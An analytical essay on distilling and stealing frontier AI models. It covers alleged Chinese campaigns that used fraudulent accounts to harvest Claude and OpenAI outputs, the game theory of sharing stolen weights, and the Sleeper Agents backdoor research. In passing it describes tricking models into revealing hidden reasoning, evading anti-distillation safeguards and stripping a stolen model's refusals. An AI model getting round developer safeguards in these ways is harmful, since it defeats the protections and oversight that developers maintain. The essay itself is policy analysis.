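Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.07 and Melbourne 0.03. A student that gives them 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 has a loss of 0.76, using natural logarithms. A perfect match would lower the loss to 0.39, which reflects the teacher's own uncertainty. Training would raise the student's probability for Canberra and lower the other two, and still teach it that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

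A customer of a closed model usually sees only the word "Canberra", though some services have also shown the scores of a few leading tokens. The customer can train a model on the text, treating the chosen word as if its probability were 1. He could also estimate the teacher's probabilities by asking the same question many times, since the answers would appear in roughly those proportions. But he would need about 300 answers to estimate Melbourne's 3 percent with a typical error of one percentage point. Someone who has the weights can get the probability of every token from a single calculation.

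In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean showed how much a teacher model's probabilities can help. A speech recognition model trained on only the correct labels for 3 percent of their data classified 44.5 percent of test samples correctly. Using the teacher's probabilities for the same 3 percent raised this to 57.0 percent, close to the 58.9 percent of a model trained on all the data. The advantage is probably smaller for a language model that learns from long written solutions, since each solution already contains thousands of informative tokens. Matching probabilities also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. A company with its own vocabulary would have to convert the probabilities, train on text alone, or adopt the teacher's vocabulary, which outsiders might notice.

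Holding the weights has other advantages that may matter more. Many American developers hide the reasoning that their models write before answering, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Customers have to trick the model into revealing this reasoning, but anyone running the model can read it directly. They can also ask as many questions as their chips allow, and the developer can't ban them.

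Someone who has the stolen weights also doesn't have to wonder whether the developer has degraded the answers. In September 2026, American security agencies advised developers to subtly alter their models' responses when they suspect distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) explains that developers can also switch suspected customers to a weaker model without telling them.

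Besides having a teacher model produce answers for a student model to imitate, companies use it to remove errors and duplicates from their training data and to grade the student's attempts at hard problems, as CNAS describes. Grading lets the student learn by trial and error, so it isn't limited to the teacher's level. A fixed dataset could not grade new attempts, so a company would need continuing access to a copy of the teacher.

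### What it costs

Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Parameters are another name for weights, and the active ones are those that the model uses for a given token, since many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token:

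2 × 10¹¹ operations per token × 10¹² tokens = 2 × 10²³ operations

A trillion tokens of output would therefore take 0.2 percent as much computing as a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The rule leaves out some of the computing needed for long texts, and chips generate text less efficiently than they train, so the share of chip time would be several times higher than 0.2 percent. Even so, a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips running at a tenth of their peak speed could generate that much text in a little over three weeks.

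Training the student takes additional computation. Each token takes about six operations per active parameter in training, because the computer must also work out how to change every weight. A student as large as the teacher would need 6 × 10²³ operations for one pass through the data, which brings the total for generating the data and training the student to 0.8 percent of the large run. A student with 30 billion active parameters would need slightly fewer operations than the teacher used to generate the data.

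These figures assume that the company already has a capable student model to improve. Training one from scratch with 10²⁵ operations would take fifty times as much compute as generating the trillion tokens. Using stolen outputs therefore takes little compute mainly for companies that are already good at training models, whereas a company that received the file would not need a model of its own.

### Distillation through public services

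Nobody has caught a company distilling from stolen weights, and the nearest observed case is distillation through the services that American developers sell. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) traces accusations of this back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and found ways around its access restrictions.

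Anthropic's accusation about 16 million exchanges came the same month. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named the three accused as DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

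Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger numbers in September. The table compares Anthropic's February figures with the September ones, as Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives them. Zhipu is a Chinese developer that uses the name Z.AI abroad.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
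|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | named again |
| Zhipu | not named | 3.4 million, June and July |

Alibaba's operators allegedly made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, then used the results to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their own users' questions to Claude. In June, Anthropic had told senators that Alibaba was responsible for 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts (Tom's Hardware, 2026). This count and the other Alibaba count cover overlapping periods, so adding them could count some exchanges twice.

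Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, favours export controls against China, and relies on records that outsiders cannot check. But OpenAI has made similar accusations from its own records, and Google has described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts without naming those behind it, according to CNAS. Large-scale distillation therefore probably took place, although the volumes and each company's share are less certain.

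### The American agencies and China's reply

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI endorsed the accusations in their advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

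Saying that the state knew about the campaigns is a much weaker claim than saying it directed them, and the agencies did not accuse it of ordering them or supplying the data. CNAS suggests, based on how alike the companies' methods were, that they may have coordinated. A simpler explanation is that they bought access from the same kinds of reseller. Officials could have known about the campaigns without organizing them, because some of the traffic runs over state-linked Chinese telecom networks and Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with the security services.

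The advisory is also inconsistent in places. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, but DeepSeek had released the first versions of V3 and R1 by January. DeepSeek later updated both models, which might explain some of the entries but not the mid-2025 cut-off. The agencies also listed OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although it is not a closed model. The lists are therefore poor evidence of which models were used to train which others, though these errors don't undermine the general accusation.

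The claim about Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, is especially hard to assess. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had tried to steal proprietary functions from Anthropic's Fable model, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. The agencies later wrote that Moonshot had used "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 in July, so Fable data could have shaped the last stage of K3's training but hardly had time to influence its basic design. Moonshot told China's *National Business Daily* that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation.

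The day after the advisory, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called its accusation groundless in fact and law, according to *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said American companies had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance, AP reported in *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Four of the companies did not immediately respond to AP.

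The ministry is right that distillation is normal. Developers routinely distil their own models, and Chinese open-weight licences often permit others to train on the outputs. But the American complaint is about false accounts and breaches of terms of service. In reply, the ministry said that American companies abuse their market power by writing unfair terms and excluding whole countries.

Critics also point to how American developers obtained their own training data. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. This weakens Anthropic's moral case, but it doesn't affect whether Alibaba or Moonshot did what Anthropic alleges.

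### How much capability distillation explains

The American agencies described distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' development. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of effort but only weak evidence of results. CNAS argues more carefully that well-funded companies in a highly competitive market would be unlikely to keep distilling models if it didn't help them. That is a good reason to think the benefit is real, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is.

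A direct test would train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. But as CNAS explains, outsiders have neither the Chinese companies' base models nor their data, and a full-scale experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles. This could be because their developers distilled the skills that are easiest to extract, or because they concentrated on the most profitable ones.

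The best small-scale comparison is in DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1. DeepSeek trained a base model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters in two ways. The version trained by extensive trial and error solved 47 percent of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, while the version trained on solutions that R1 had written solved 72.6 percent. But R1 was about twenty times the size of the Alibaba model, and DeepSeek could use all of R1's reasoning, so a model near the frontier would probably gain less from another model's outputs.

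The total volume of exchanges can also be misleading. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February accusation contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It argues that even a third of this would exceed by orders of magnitude the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that, by one estimate, DeepSeek used to train R1. A third would be about 8 to 21 times as much. More importantly, DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, they contained roughly 1 to 4 billion tokens, fewer than the R1 examples, while MiniMax's would have contained well over 100 billion.

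The most informative recent evidence on the value of model outputs comes from delays reported after distillation became harder. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to a Reuters account in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Another source told Reuters that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. The sources are anonymous, and new American limits on overseas computing may have contributed to the delays. Z.AI also released a smaller update that week and credited its performance to a new design. Still, the delays suggest that the outputs of American models were useful to these companies, since losing access to them slowed development.

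Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that distillation mainly helps with post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model for particular tasks. Losing it therefore delays intermediate releases first, he says, while the large initial training run depends much more on computing power. His account fits the evidence better than the agencies' description of a critical core. Distillation probably saves these companies months of work on each release, but they must still train the base model first.

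### Whether the cheaper route replaces stolen weights

For ordinary commercial purposes, distillation reduces the need for stolen weights, because public services already give companies much of what a stolen copy could. If Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges were as long as those in Lambert's estimate, they contained between 1.4 and 3.8 trillion tokens, more than in the example above. American data centres did the computing, leaving Chinese chips free for other work, whereas a stolen copy would have to run on the thief's own machines. A company can also benefit from distillation by others. CNAS notes that once one developer publishes an improved open-weight model, its Chinese rivals can learn from it freely.

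The campaigns also show strong demand for the outputs of the leading American models. If the accusations are true, several major companies are willing to deceive a supplier to get them. Accepting material from an intelligence service is a more serious step, but training data from a stolen copy would be very similar to what these companies already use, so their engineers would know how to work with it.

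As American developers improve their safeguards against distillation, a stolen model's outputs become more valuable. So far, companies seem to respond by switching to other publicly available models. One of Reuters' sources said Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to exploit. A stolen copy would become much more attractive if every leading developer blocked distillation, or if the best models were available only to selected customers.

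It would also offer abilities that developers withhold from the public. Zhipu first targeted the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, then switched to an older model because Fable's defences were harder to beat, according to Infobae's account of Anthropic's report. Someone with Fable's weights could remove its refusals and would face no outside filters. But hacking is also the ability an intelligence service would most want for itself, so it may be reluctant to share it with a company.

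## Why a state would share the weights or keep them to itself

A state that has stolen a frontier model can leave it with the intelligence service that took it, give it to the military, build a central AI project around it, or supply it to one or more companies. It can combine these options, since copying the weights costs almost nothing. But sharing is hard to undo, because the state can't make people forget what they have seen. A cautious government therefore has a reason to start with few recipients and add others later.

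The intelligence service is the simplest place to keep the model. Its staff could use it to look for flaws in foreign software, sort intercepted messages or write to people they want to recruit in ways meant to lure them, and no one outside the service would need to know about the model. The armed forces could use it for similar work and for weapons research, but they would involve more staff and contractors.

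A central project would gather the country's best AI researchers and much of its computing power in one guarded place. This would suit a government that mainly wants the stolen model to help build the next one. Giving the weights to an existing company would be quicker. Giving them to several would spread the benefits and keep the companies competing, but each additional company would add engineers and executives who might reveal the theft.

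It isn't obvious which Chinese company the state would choose. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and are first in line for the best domestic ones, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot need the help more, since they make no profit and must keep releasing new models to raise money. The state might choose a large company because it could put the model to use fastest, or a smaller one if it worried about losing its smaller developers.

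### The case for sharing

The argument for giving the model to companies rests on three premises:

1. Companies have the engineers and chips needed to make good use of it.
2. Weights lose most of their value within months, so a service that keeps them to itself wastes them.
3. The state wants strong companies as well as well-informed spies.

The premise about engineers holds for China, where DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all trained models not far behind the frontier and no government laboratory seems to have matched them. The premise about chips is weaker, because the companies are short of chips.

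The best-known evidence of the shortage comes from remarks to investors by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which leaked in July 2026. The AI policy newsletter Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that, by his account, training a frontier model would take 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, of which Huawei could supply him with just 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. The 200,000 chips would have been more than a quarter of the 750,000 that Huawei expected to make that year for all its customers. Fan and Li (2026) describe the remarks as widely attributed to Liang and report that DeepSeek suspended a fundraising round days after they spread. The suspension suggests that the leak was genuine, although the exact figures could be wrong.

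Later reports also describe a shortage of computing power. In September TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to answer users' questions, not to train models. Outlook Business reported that filling the order could take more than a year, partly because Huawei lacks advanced memory. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, said that by November DeepSeek was limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read, to free computing power for training. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, they would provide only about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's output.

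The shortage makes stolen weights more valuable, because the victim has already done the training for which Chinese companies lack chips. It would be less of an obstacle to running the model, at least for research. Liang reportedly described his 16,000 Huawei chips as equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Each of those Nvidia chips can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. At a tenth of that speed, running a model with 100 billion active parameters, they would produce:

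4,000 chips × 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ÷ 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token = 4 million tokens per second

This is about 350 billion tokens a day, or 35 million for each of 10,000 researchers. A computing allotment far too small to train a frontier model could therefore run a stolen one for much of a country's research staff, even one several times larger than in this example.

A government could get that many chips without help from an AI company. Pravda.ru's *DeepSeek считает юани* lists state-owned China Mobile as the largest buyer of Huawei's 950 chips, with orders worth 47 billion yuan, though the Russian news site is a weak source. The state would need companies mainly for their engineers and for reaching a mass market.

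### How quickly the weights lose value

The premise that weights lose their value within months has good support. China's best models perform about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Suppose that Chinese companies would match the stolen model by themselves in that time, and that its advantage shrinks steadily until they do. If the service waits d months before sharing, the share of the original value that remains is:

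((6.5 − d) ÷ 6.5)²

The fraction is squared because a delay reduces both the time left to use the model and its advantage over domestic models at the start of that time. If a service spent three months checking the model before passing it on, the model would lose about 71 percent of its value to companies. New American restrictions on chips and distillation may widen the gap between the two countries, which would keep stolen weights useful for longer.

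However, the short life of a stolen model is also a reason to keep it secret. If every model is out of date within a year, the lasting asset is the ability to steal the next one, and sharing the weights puts that ability at risk. Whether the service should share them quickly or keep them to itself depends largely on whether it expects to be able to steal another model.

### Whether the state wants strong companies

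China's government takes an interest in its AI companies. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes a February 2025 meeting between Xi Jinping and technology executives, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* lists the state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund among DeepSeek's investors, so the state would gain financially if stolen weights made the company more valuable.

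But the Chinese government has sometimes put self-reliance ahead of quick gains. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's better chips, in January 2026, and Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect domestic chipmakers. A government that makes its companies do without legal American chips might not want them to depend on stolen American models. The comparison isn't exact, because imported chips take sales from Huawei, whereas a stolen model could help a Chinese developer improve its own.

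Companies already get much of the benefit of stolen weights through distillation. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that, judging by computing power alone, China's models should be about 13 months behind. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap. As long as distillation works, stolen weights can help only with the remaining half.

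### What exposure would cost

The case for secrecy is that sharing makes exposure more likely, and that exposure would harm the state more than sharing would help its companies. The victim would cut off the access the thief had used, other developers would tighten their security, and the victim's government might retaliate.

Intelligence services face a similar problem when they consider publishing what they know. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson study states that discover another country breaking international rules, for instance by building a hidden nuclear site. Publishing the evidence helps incriminate the offender, but it may also reveal how the state obtained it. They use the term "adaptation costs" for the harm that follows when others change their behaviour in response. A state that expects both real benefit and real harm from disclosure faces what they call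 a disclosure dilemma, and it discloses if the benefit is greater.

The Cuban Missile Crisis shows both sides of this dilemma. In October 1962 the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba and won diplomatic support. The following March the director of the CIA circulated an assessment that the disclosures had damaged American intelligence collection, as Carnegie and Carson recount. In 1978 the American government instead kept private clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, even though officials recognized that publicity would help stop the programme.

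A thief that shares stolen weights gains commercially or scientifically, rather than diplomatically as a state disclosing intelligence would, but it runs much the same risk that the target will adapt and cut off its access. Carnegie and Carson point out that disclosure does the discloser little harm when the target can't adapt or already knows. A developer that discovers a break-in will close the access whatever the thief does with the file, so the thief has one less reason to keep the file secret. If the developer announces the theft, wider sharing may become more likely, although the thief would still have to worry about retaliation against whoever received the model.

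Carnegie and Carson also describe a middle course, in which a state gives its evidence only to an international body that can keep it confidential. The United States withheld intelligence from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, then shared it once the tribunal had procedures to protect it. A state with stolen weights could similarly share them only with a small team with security clearances, or use them to generate training data and share that without naming the source. Hiding the source may work better for weights than for evidence of a crime, because an accusation is less credible without the details that reveal its source, while training data can improve a model even if nobody knows where the data came from.

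The value of the access is hard to judge. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon, who worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was 90 percent sure Chinese spies were inside both companies. This is one person's opinion, and no public evidence confirms it. If he is right, exposure would endanger sources who could help steal several more models.

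But the theft itself might end the state's access, even if the weights stay secret. In the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee suggests that attackers may get only "one chance" because developers would tighten security afterwards, though he wouldn't be surprised if they got many, since security is hard. If the state has only one chance, sharing the weights wouldn't endanger future thefts, so secrecy matters most to a state that expects to keep stealing.

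### What retaliation might look like

The American chip rules of November 2026 give some idea of how Washington might respond. The Commerce Department said data centres would need an American licence to rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. The Institute for Progress had estimated that such remote access supplied nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power, Hindustan Times reported. The announcement came soon after reports of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive of a Singapore cloud company, whom some American media called a suspected Chinese spy. AFP could not verify the suspicion, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. China's commerce ministry called the rules an abuse of export controls.

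The scandal may only have hastened a decision that was already likely, since Congress was considering a bill against remote access in July. But if an unproven suspicion about one person could help bring about that decision, proof that China had stolen a frontier model would probably lead to harsher penalties. Those penalties would also affect companies that had never seen the weights.

On the other hand, penalties deter a state less if it expects them anyway. American officials were already discussing sanctions over distillation alone, so a Chinese leader might reason that Chinese companies would be punished for copying American models in any case. But the United States could still add further penalties. American lawmakers are considering tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, for example, which would hurt the domestic chip industry that Beijing wants to build.

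### Fear of sabotage, political rules and rival agencies

A thief also has to consider that the developer may have tampered with the model, as the CIA did with the designs it fed to Soviet buyers. The developer could train in a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. A recipient could test a stolen model thoroughly and still miss a trigger it hadn't thought of.

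The risk of sabotage is a reason to be careful with the model, but not necessarily to keep it from companies. A hidden flaw in a hacking tool could expose an intelligence operation, while many of a chatbot's mistakes are merely embarrassing. Company engineers are also among the people best qualified to look for a backdoor. A state that fears sabotage might use the model mainly for work it can check, such as mathematical proofs.

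China's political content rules are a smaller obstacle. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values", and an American model would readily discuss subjects that Chinese censors forbid. But the measures don't apply to a model that a company uses only for internal research. Further training can also change a model's political answers. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to discuss about 300 topics it considered censored. A Chinese company could similarly retrain a stolen model to avoid forbidden subjects before offering it to customers.

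Rivalry between agencies may matter more. The service that steals the weights would lose its sources if the theft were discovered, while the benefits of sharing would go mostly to companies and the ministries that promote them. If the decision were its own, the service would probably share less than the country's leaders would like. It might also keep the weights from other agencies to preserve its own importance, or offer them the weights to win credit. The Soviet Union addressed this by having a central commission decide who received what. Outsiders don't know who would make the decision in China, but a leader who wanted companies to have the model could overrule the service.

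### A rule for deciding

The benefits and costs of sharing can be put into a simple rule. The state should share if:

V > P × C

V is the value that sharing adds, over the model's useful life, to what the service could get from the model alone. P is how much sharing raises the probability of exposure, and C is the harm exposure would do to the state.

P depends partly on how many people know the secret. Suppose that each of n informed people has the same chance, q, of giving it away during the model's useful life, and that they act independently. The probability that at least one of them does so is:

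P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table shows the results for a chance of 0.5 percent and 1 percent per person. Four hundred people could be 80 informed people at each of five companies.

| Informed people | P if each has a 0.5% chance | P if each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 18% |
| 139 | 50% | 75% |
| 400 | 87% | 98% |

The assumed 0.5 percent is not outlandish. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) uses the same figure for a related quantity, the share of well-placed staff at a leading American AI company who are passing secrets to China. He notes that it roughly matches the rate of spies among the thousand most important people in the Manhattan Project.

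To illustrate the rule, suppose that exposure would do a state 100 units of harm. Giving the weights to five companies adds 80 units of value, but if 400 people know about it, the expected harm is 87, so the state loses 7 units on average. Passing on training data through 20 people adds only 30 units of value, but the expected harm is 10, so the state gains 20 units on average.

The formula also suggests that a partly shared secret is likely to spread, because a state that has already told hundreds of people has little reason not to tell a few more. The first person to learn the secret adds 0.5 percentage points to the probability of exposure, while the 401st adds less than 0.1 because somebody has probably talked by then.

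### What the independence assumption hides

In practice, people who share a secret do not act independently. Those at one company, for example, have the same employer, pay and security officers. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that discipline is perfect and nobody leaks, and a 50 percent chance that it is poor and each person has a 1 percent chance of leaking. The average chance per person is still 0.5 percent, but the probability of exposure with 400 people falls from 87 percent to 49 percent, because half the time there is no risk. With 20 people, it hardly changes. A state that trusts its security might therefore share more widely than the table suggests.

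The formula also leaves out events that could expose everything at once, which add to the risk of sharing the weights with even a very small team. Vetrov could betray the Soviet programme because of his position in the KGB, not because too many engineers had seen stolen designs. An American agency might intercept a message about the hand-over, or outsiders might recognise the model from its behaviour.

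People also differ in how likely they are to talk. A service would first tell the people it trusted most, so the average person's chance of leaking the secret would probably rise as the group grew. Keeping the group small reduces the risk but does not make it negligible.

If the state expects to steal again and has more to lose from retaliation, the rule favours keeping the weights inside the service and perhaps passing on training data. If the victim already knows about the theft, or the service has lost its access anyway, C is smaller and giving them to a company becomes more attractive.

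### What other writers expect

Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. If the developer hadn't yet released the model, it could do so and undercut the thief. He sees more value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. If such a model let its developer do research five times as fast, a thief could speed up its own work in the same way. He thinks a state is unlikely to publish stolen weights because doing so would seriously harm its diplomatic relations and the developer could easily recognise its model.

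Banerjee's reasoning about profits is sensible, though he calls his post hastily written. It is a stronger argument against selling the model abroad than against giving it to domestic companies. If the main use of a stolen model is AI research, the state needs AI researchers, and in China many of the best ones work at companies.

In *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects China to steal important American models because American companies will not secure them well enough in time. He thinks very superhuman AI will probably be the only exception, because security will have improved by then. After the thefts, the two countries would differ mainly in their computing power, how quickly they could adapt a stolen model, and how well they used it. He considers computing power the most important of these, so he wants export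 controls to cover chips for running models as well as for training them.

This argument treats China as a single actor. Greenblatt says competitive Chinese companies would shorten the time needed to adapt stolen models. This assumes that the companies get the models or that their engineers go to work for the state. If the service that stole a model kept it to itself, Chinese companies could remain behind even though their government had the best American model.

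The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) imagines a state that solves this problem by centralising. In mid-2026, the Chinese government begins to merge the country's leading researchers into a collective led by a fictional company, DeepCent, and sends over 80 percent of new chips to a single guarded site. Its spies think they may be able to steal an American model's weights only once, so its leaders must choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one.

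In the scenario, China steals a model called Agent-2 in February 2027 with the help of an insider. The thieves copy around 4 percent of the file from each of about 25 servers, in less than two hours. The American company notices the unusual traffic almost at once. The US president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has cut the site off from outside networks. DeepCent then uses Agent-2 to speed up its own AI research.

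In this story the central project and the favoured company are almost the same organization, so sharing the weights with the company gives few more people access to them. The Americans also know about the theft from the start, so there is much less reason for secrecy. Both conditions make sharing look easier than it would be after an unnoticed theft.

So far China hasn't centralised in this way. In late 2026 its companies were still competing for Huawei's chips and investors' money. Ten of them released 16 models in September, according to a Nikkei count cited by NDTV. The government could still merge them in an emergency, and the scenario is a plausible account of what might follow, but it is weak evidence about what China would do with a stolen model today.

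Banerjee and *AI 2027* agree that a stolen model is most valuable for building better AI. If that is right, a state would want to give the model to its best researchers and keep rivals from learning about it. Public release would then make sense only for an older model, or for a derived model that revealed little.

### If the thief were Russia

Russia would have less reason to share because it has few chips and no developer near the frontier. Banerjee's example of a state that could not compete with OpenAI on price is Russia. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies fail to steal Agent-2, and the research secrets they obtain are of little use without a strong AI project at home. Weights would be more useful, since Russia could run a model that it could not train itself. Its intelligence services and armed forces would be the obvious users.

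If Russia did want to share stolen weights with a company, a natural choice would be Sberbank, a large, majority state-owned bank that develops its own AI models. But the bank might not gain much over using free alternatives. Another Russian bank, T-Bank, has built language models on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, so a stolen American model would have to be much better than the best Chinese one to justify the trouble.

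Russia also has less to lose from exposure, because Western governments have imposed heavy sanctions on its banks and technology companies since 2022. This makes Banerjee's argument about diplomatic consequences weaker for Russia than for China. Russia could also publish the weights anonymously to hurt American developers, without involving a company. American prosecutors say that Russian military intelligence did something similar in 2016, when it stole Democratic Party emails and released them through websites that hid its role.

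### If the United States were behind

The United States currently has little reason to steal Chinese weights, because most leading Chinese developers publish their best models. Greenblatt expects the United States would steal them if Chinese companies took the lead and stopped publishing. American agencies could justify the theft on national security grounds. Their rule against stealing for commercial advantage would not stop them from keeping the model or using it in a military project.

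American companies could make more use of a stolen model than Chinese ones could, because the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. That would put pressure on the US government to share the weights. The government could argue that a company needed the model for defence work, but it would still struggle to justify favouring one company over its rivals, and a leak could lead to lawsuits and congressional hearings. House committees were already investigating Airbnb and Anysphere in 2026 over their use of Chinese AI models, so an agency that secretly gave an American company a stolen one would take a considerable political risk.

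## Whether a company would use the model and publish a version of it

A company that receives a stolen model from an intelligence service must decide whether to accept it, whether to sell a service that runs on it, and whether to publish weights. It could accept the model and use it only for research, or sell access for years without publishing anything. The public gets weights only if the company publishes them, and the company can't undo that.

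These decisions also depend on what the company knows. If its leaders know the model is stolen, they have to weigh the gains against what would happen if the theft became public. If the state has disguised the stolen model's answers as data from a reseller, the leaders believe they are training an ordinary model on that data, and will decide whether to publish it as they would for any other model.

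### Accepting the material

The state can deceive a company only about training data, since engineers who installed the full weights file would know that it wasn't theirs. Even within the company, the head of research might know where a dataset came from while the engineers, the board and the investors do not. Colleagues may then press him to publish a model trained on it, and he can't tell them why that would be unwise.

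A Chinese company would find it awkward to openly refuse a stolen frontier model, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work. The law doesn't clearly require a company to build products on what an agency gives it, so a reluctant company could accept the model and make little use of it. But its executives would have to consider that a less scrupulous rival may use the model.

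Accepting the file could also taint the company's later work, because once its engineers have studied a stolen model, the company can no longer show that it designed its next model independently. Companies that fear trade-secret suits sometimes use a clean room, where only people who have never seen the rival's material write the product. A Chinese developer could do the same, but then the engineers who had studied the stolen model couldn't help build the next one, and getting that help is the main reason for having the stolen model.

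### Selling access

A company that sells access to the model keeps the weights on its own machines, so outsiders can test how the model behaves but can't inspect the weights. In China, the company would also face little competition from the original developer. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude there, so Banerjee's argument that the developer would undercut a thief applies mainly outside China.

The income could be considerable. Alibaba charges $4.50 per million tokens of output for its newest flagship model, Qwen4-Max, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026). The 16,000 Huawei chips that DeepSeek's founder reportedly could get would generate about 4 million tokens per second with a model of 100 billion active parameters. At Alibaba's price they would earn:

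$4.50 per million tokens × 4 million tokens per second × 31.5 million seconds per year ≈ $570 million per year

This estimate assumes that the chips are always busy, and it ignores fees for input and the cost of hardware and power. The amount would be a great deal of money for Moonshot or DeepSeek. Alibaba had revenue of about $137 billion in the year to March 2025. The amount would be 0.4 percent of that, which is hardly worth risking Alibaba's access to American investors and banks.

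### Why Chinese companies publish weights

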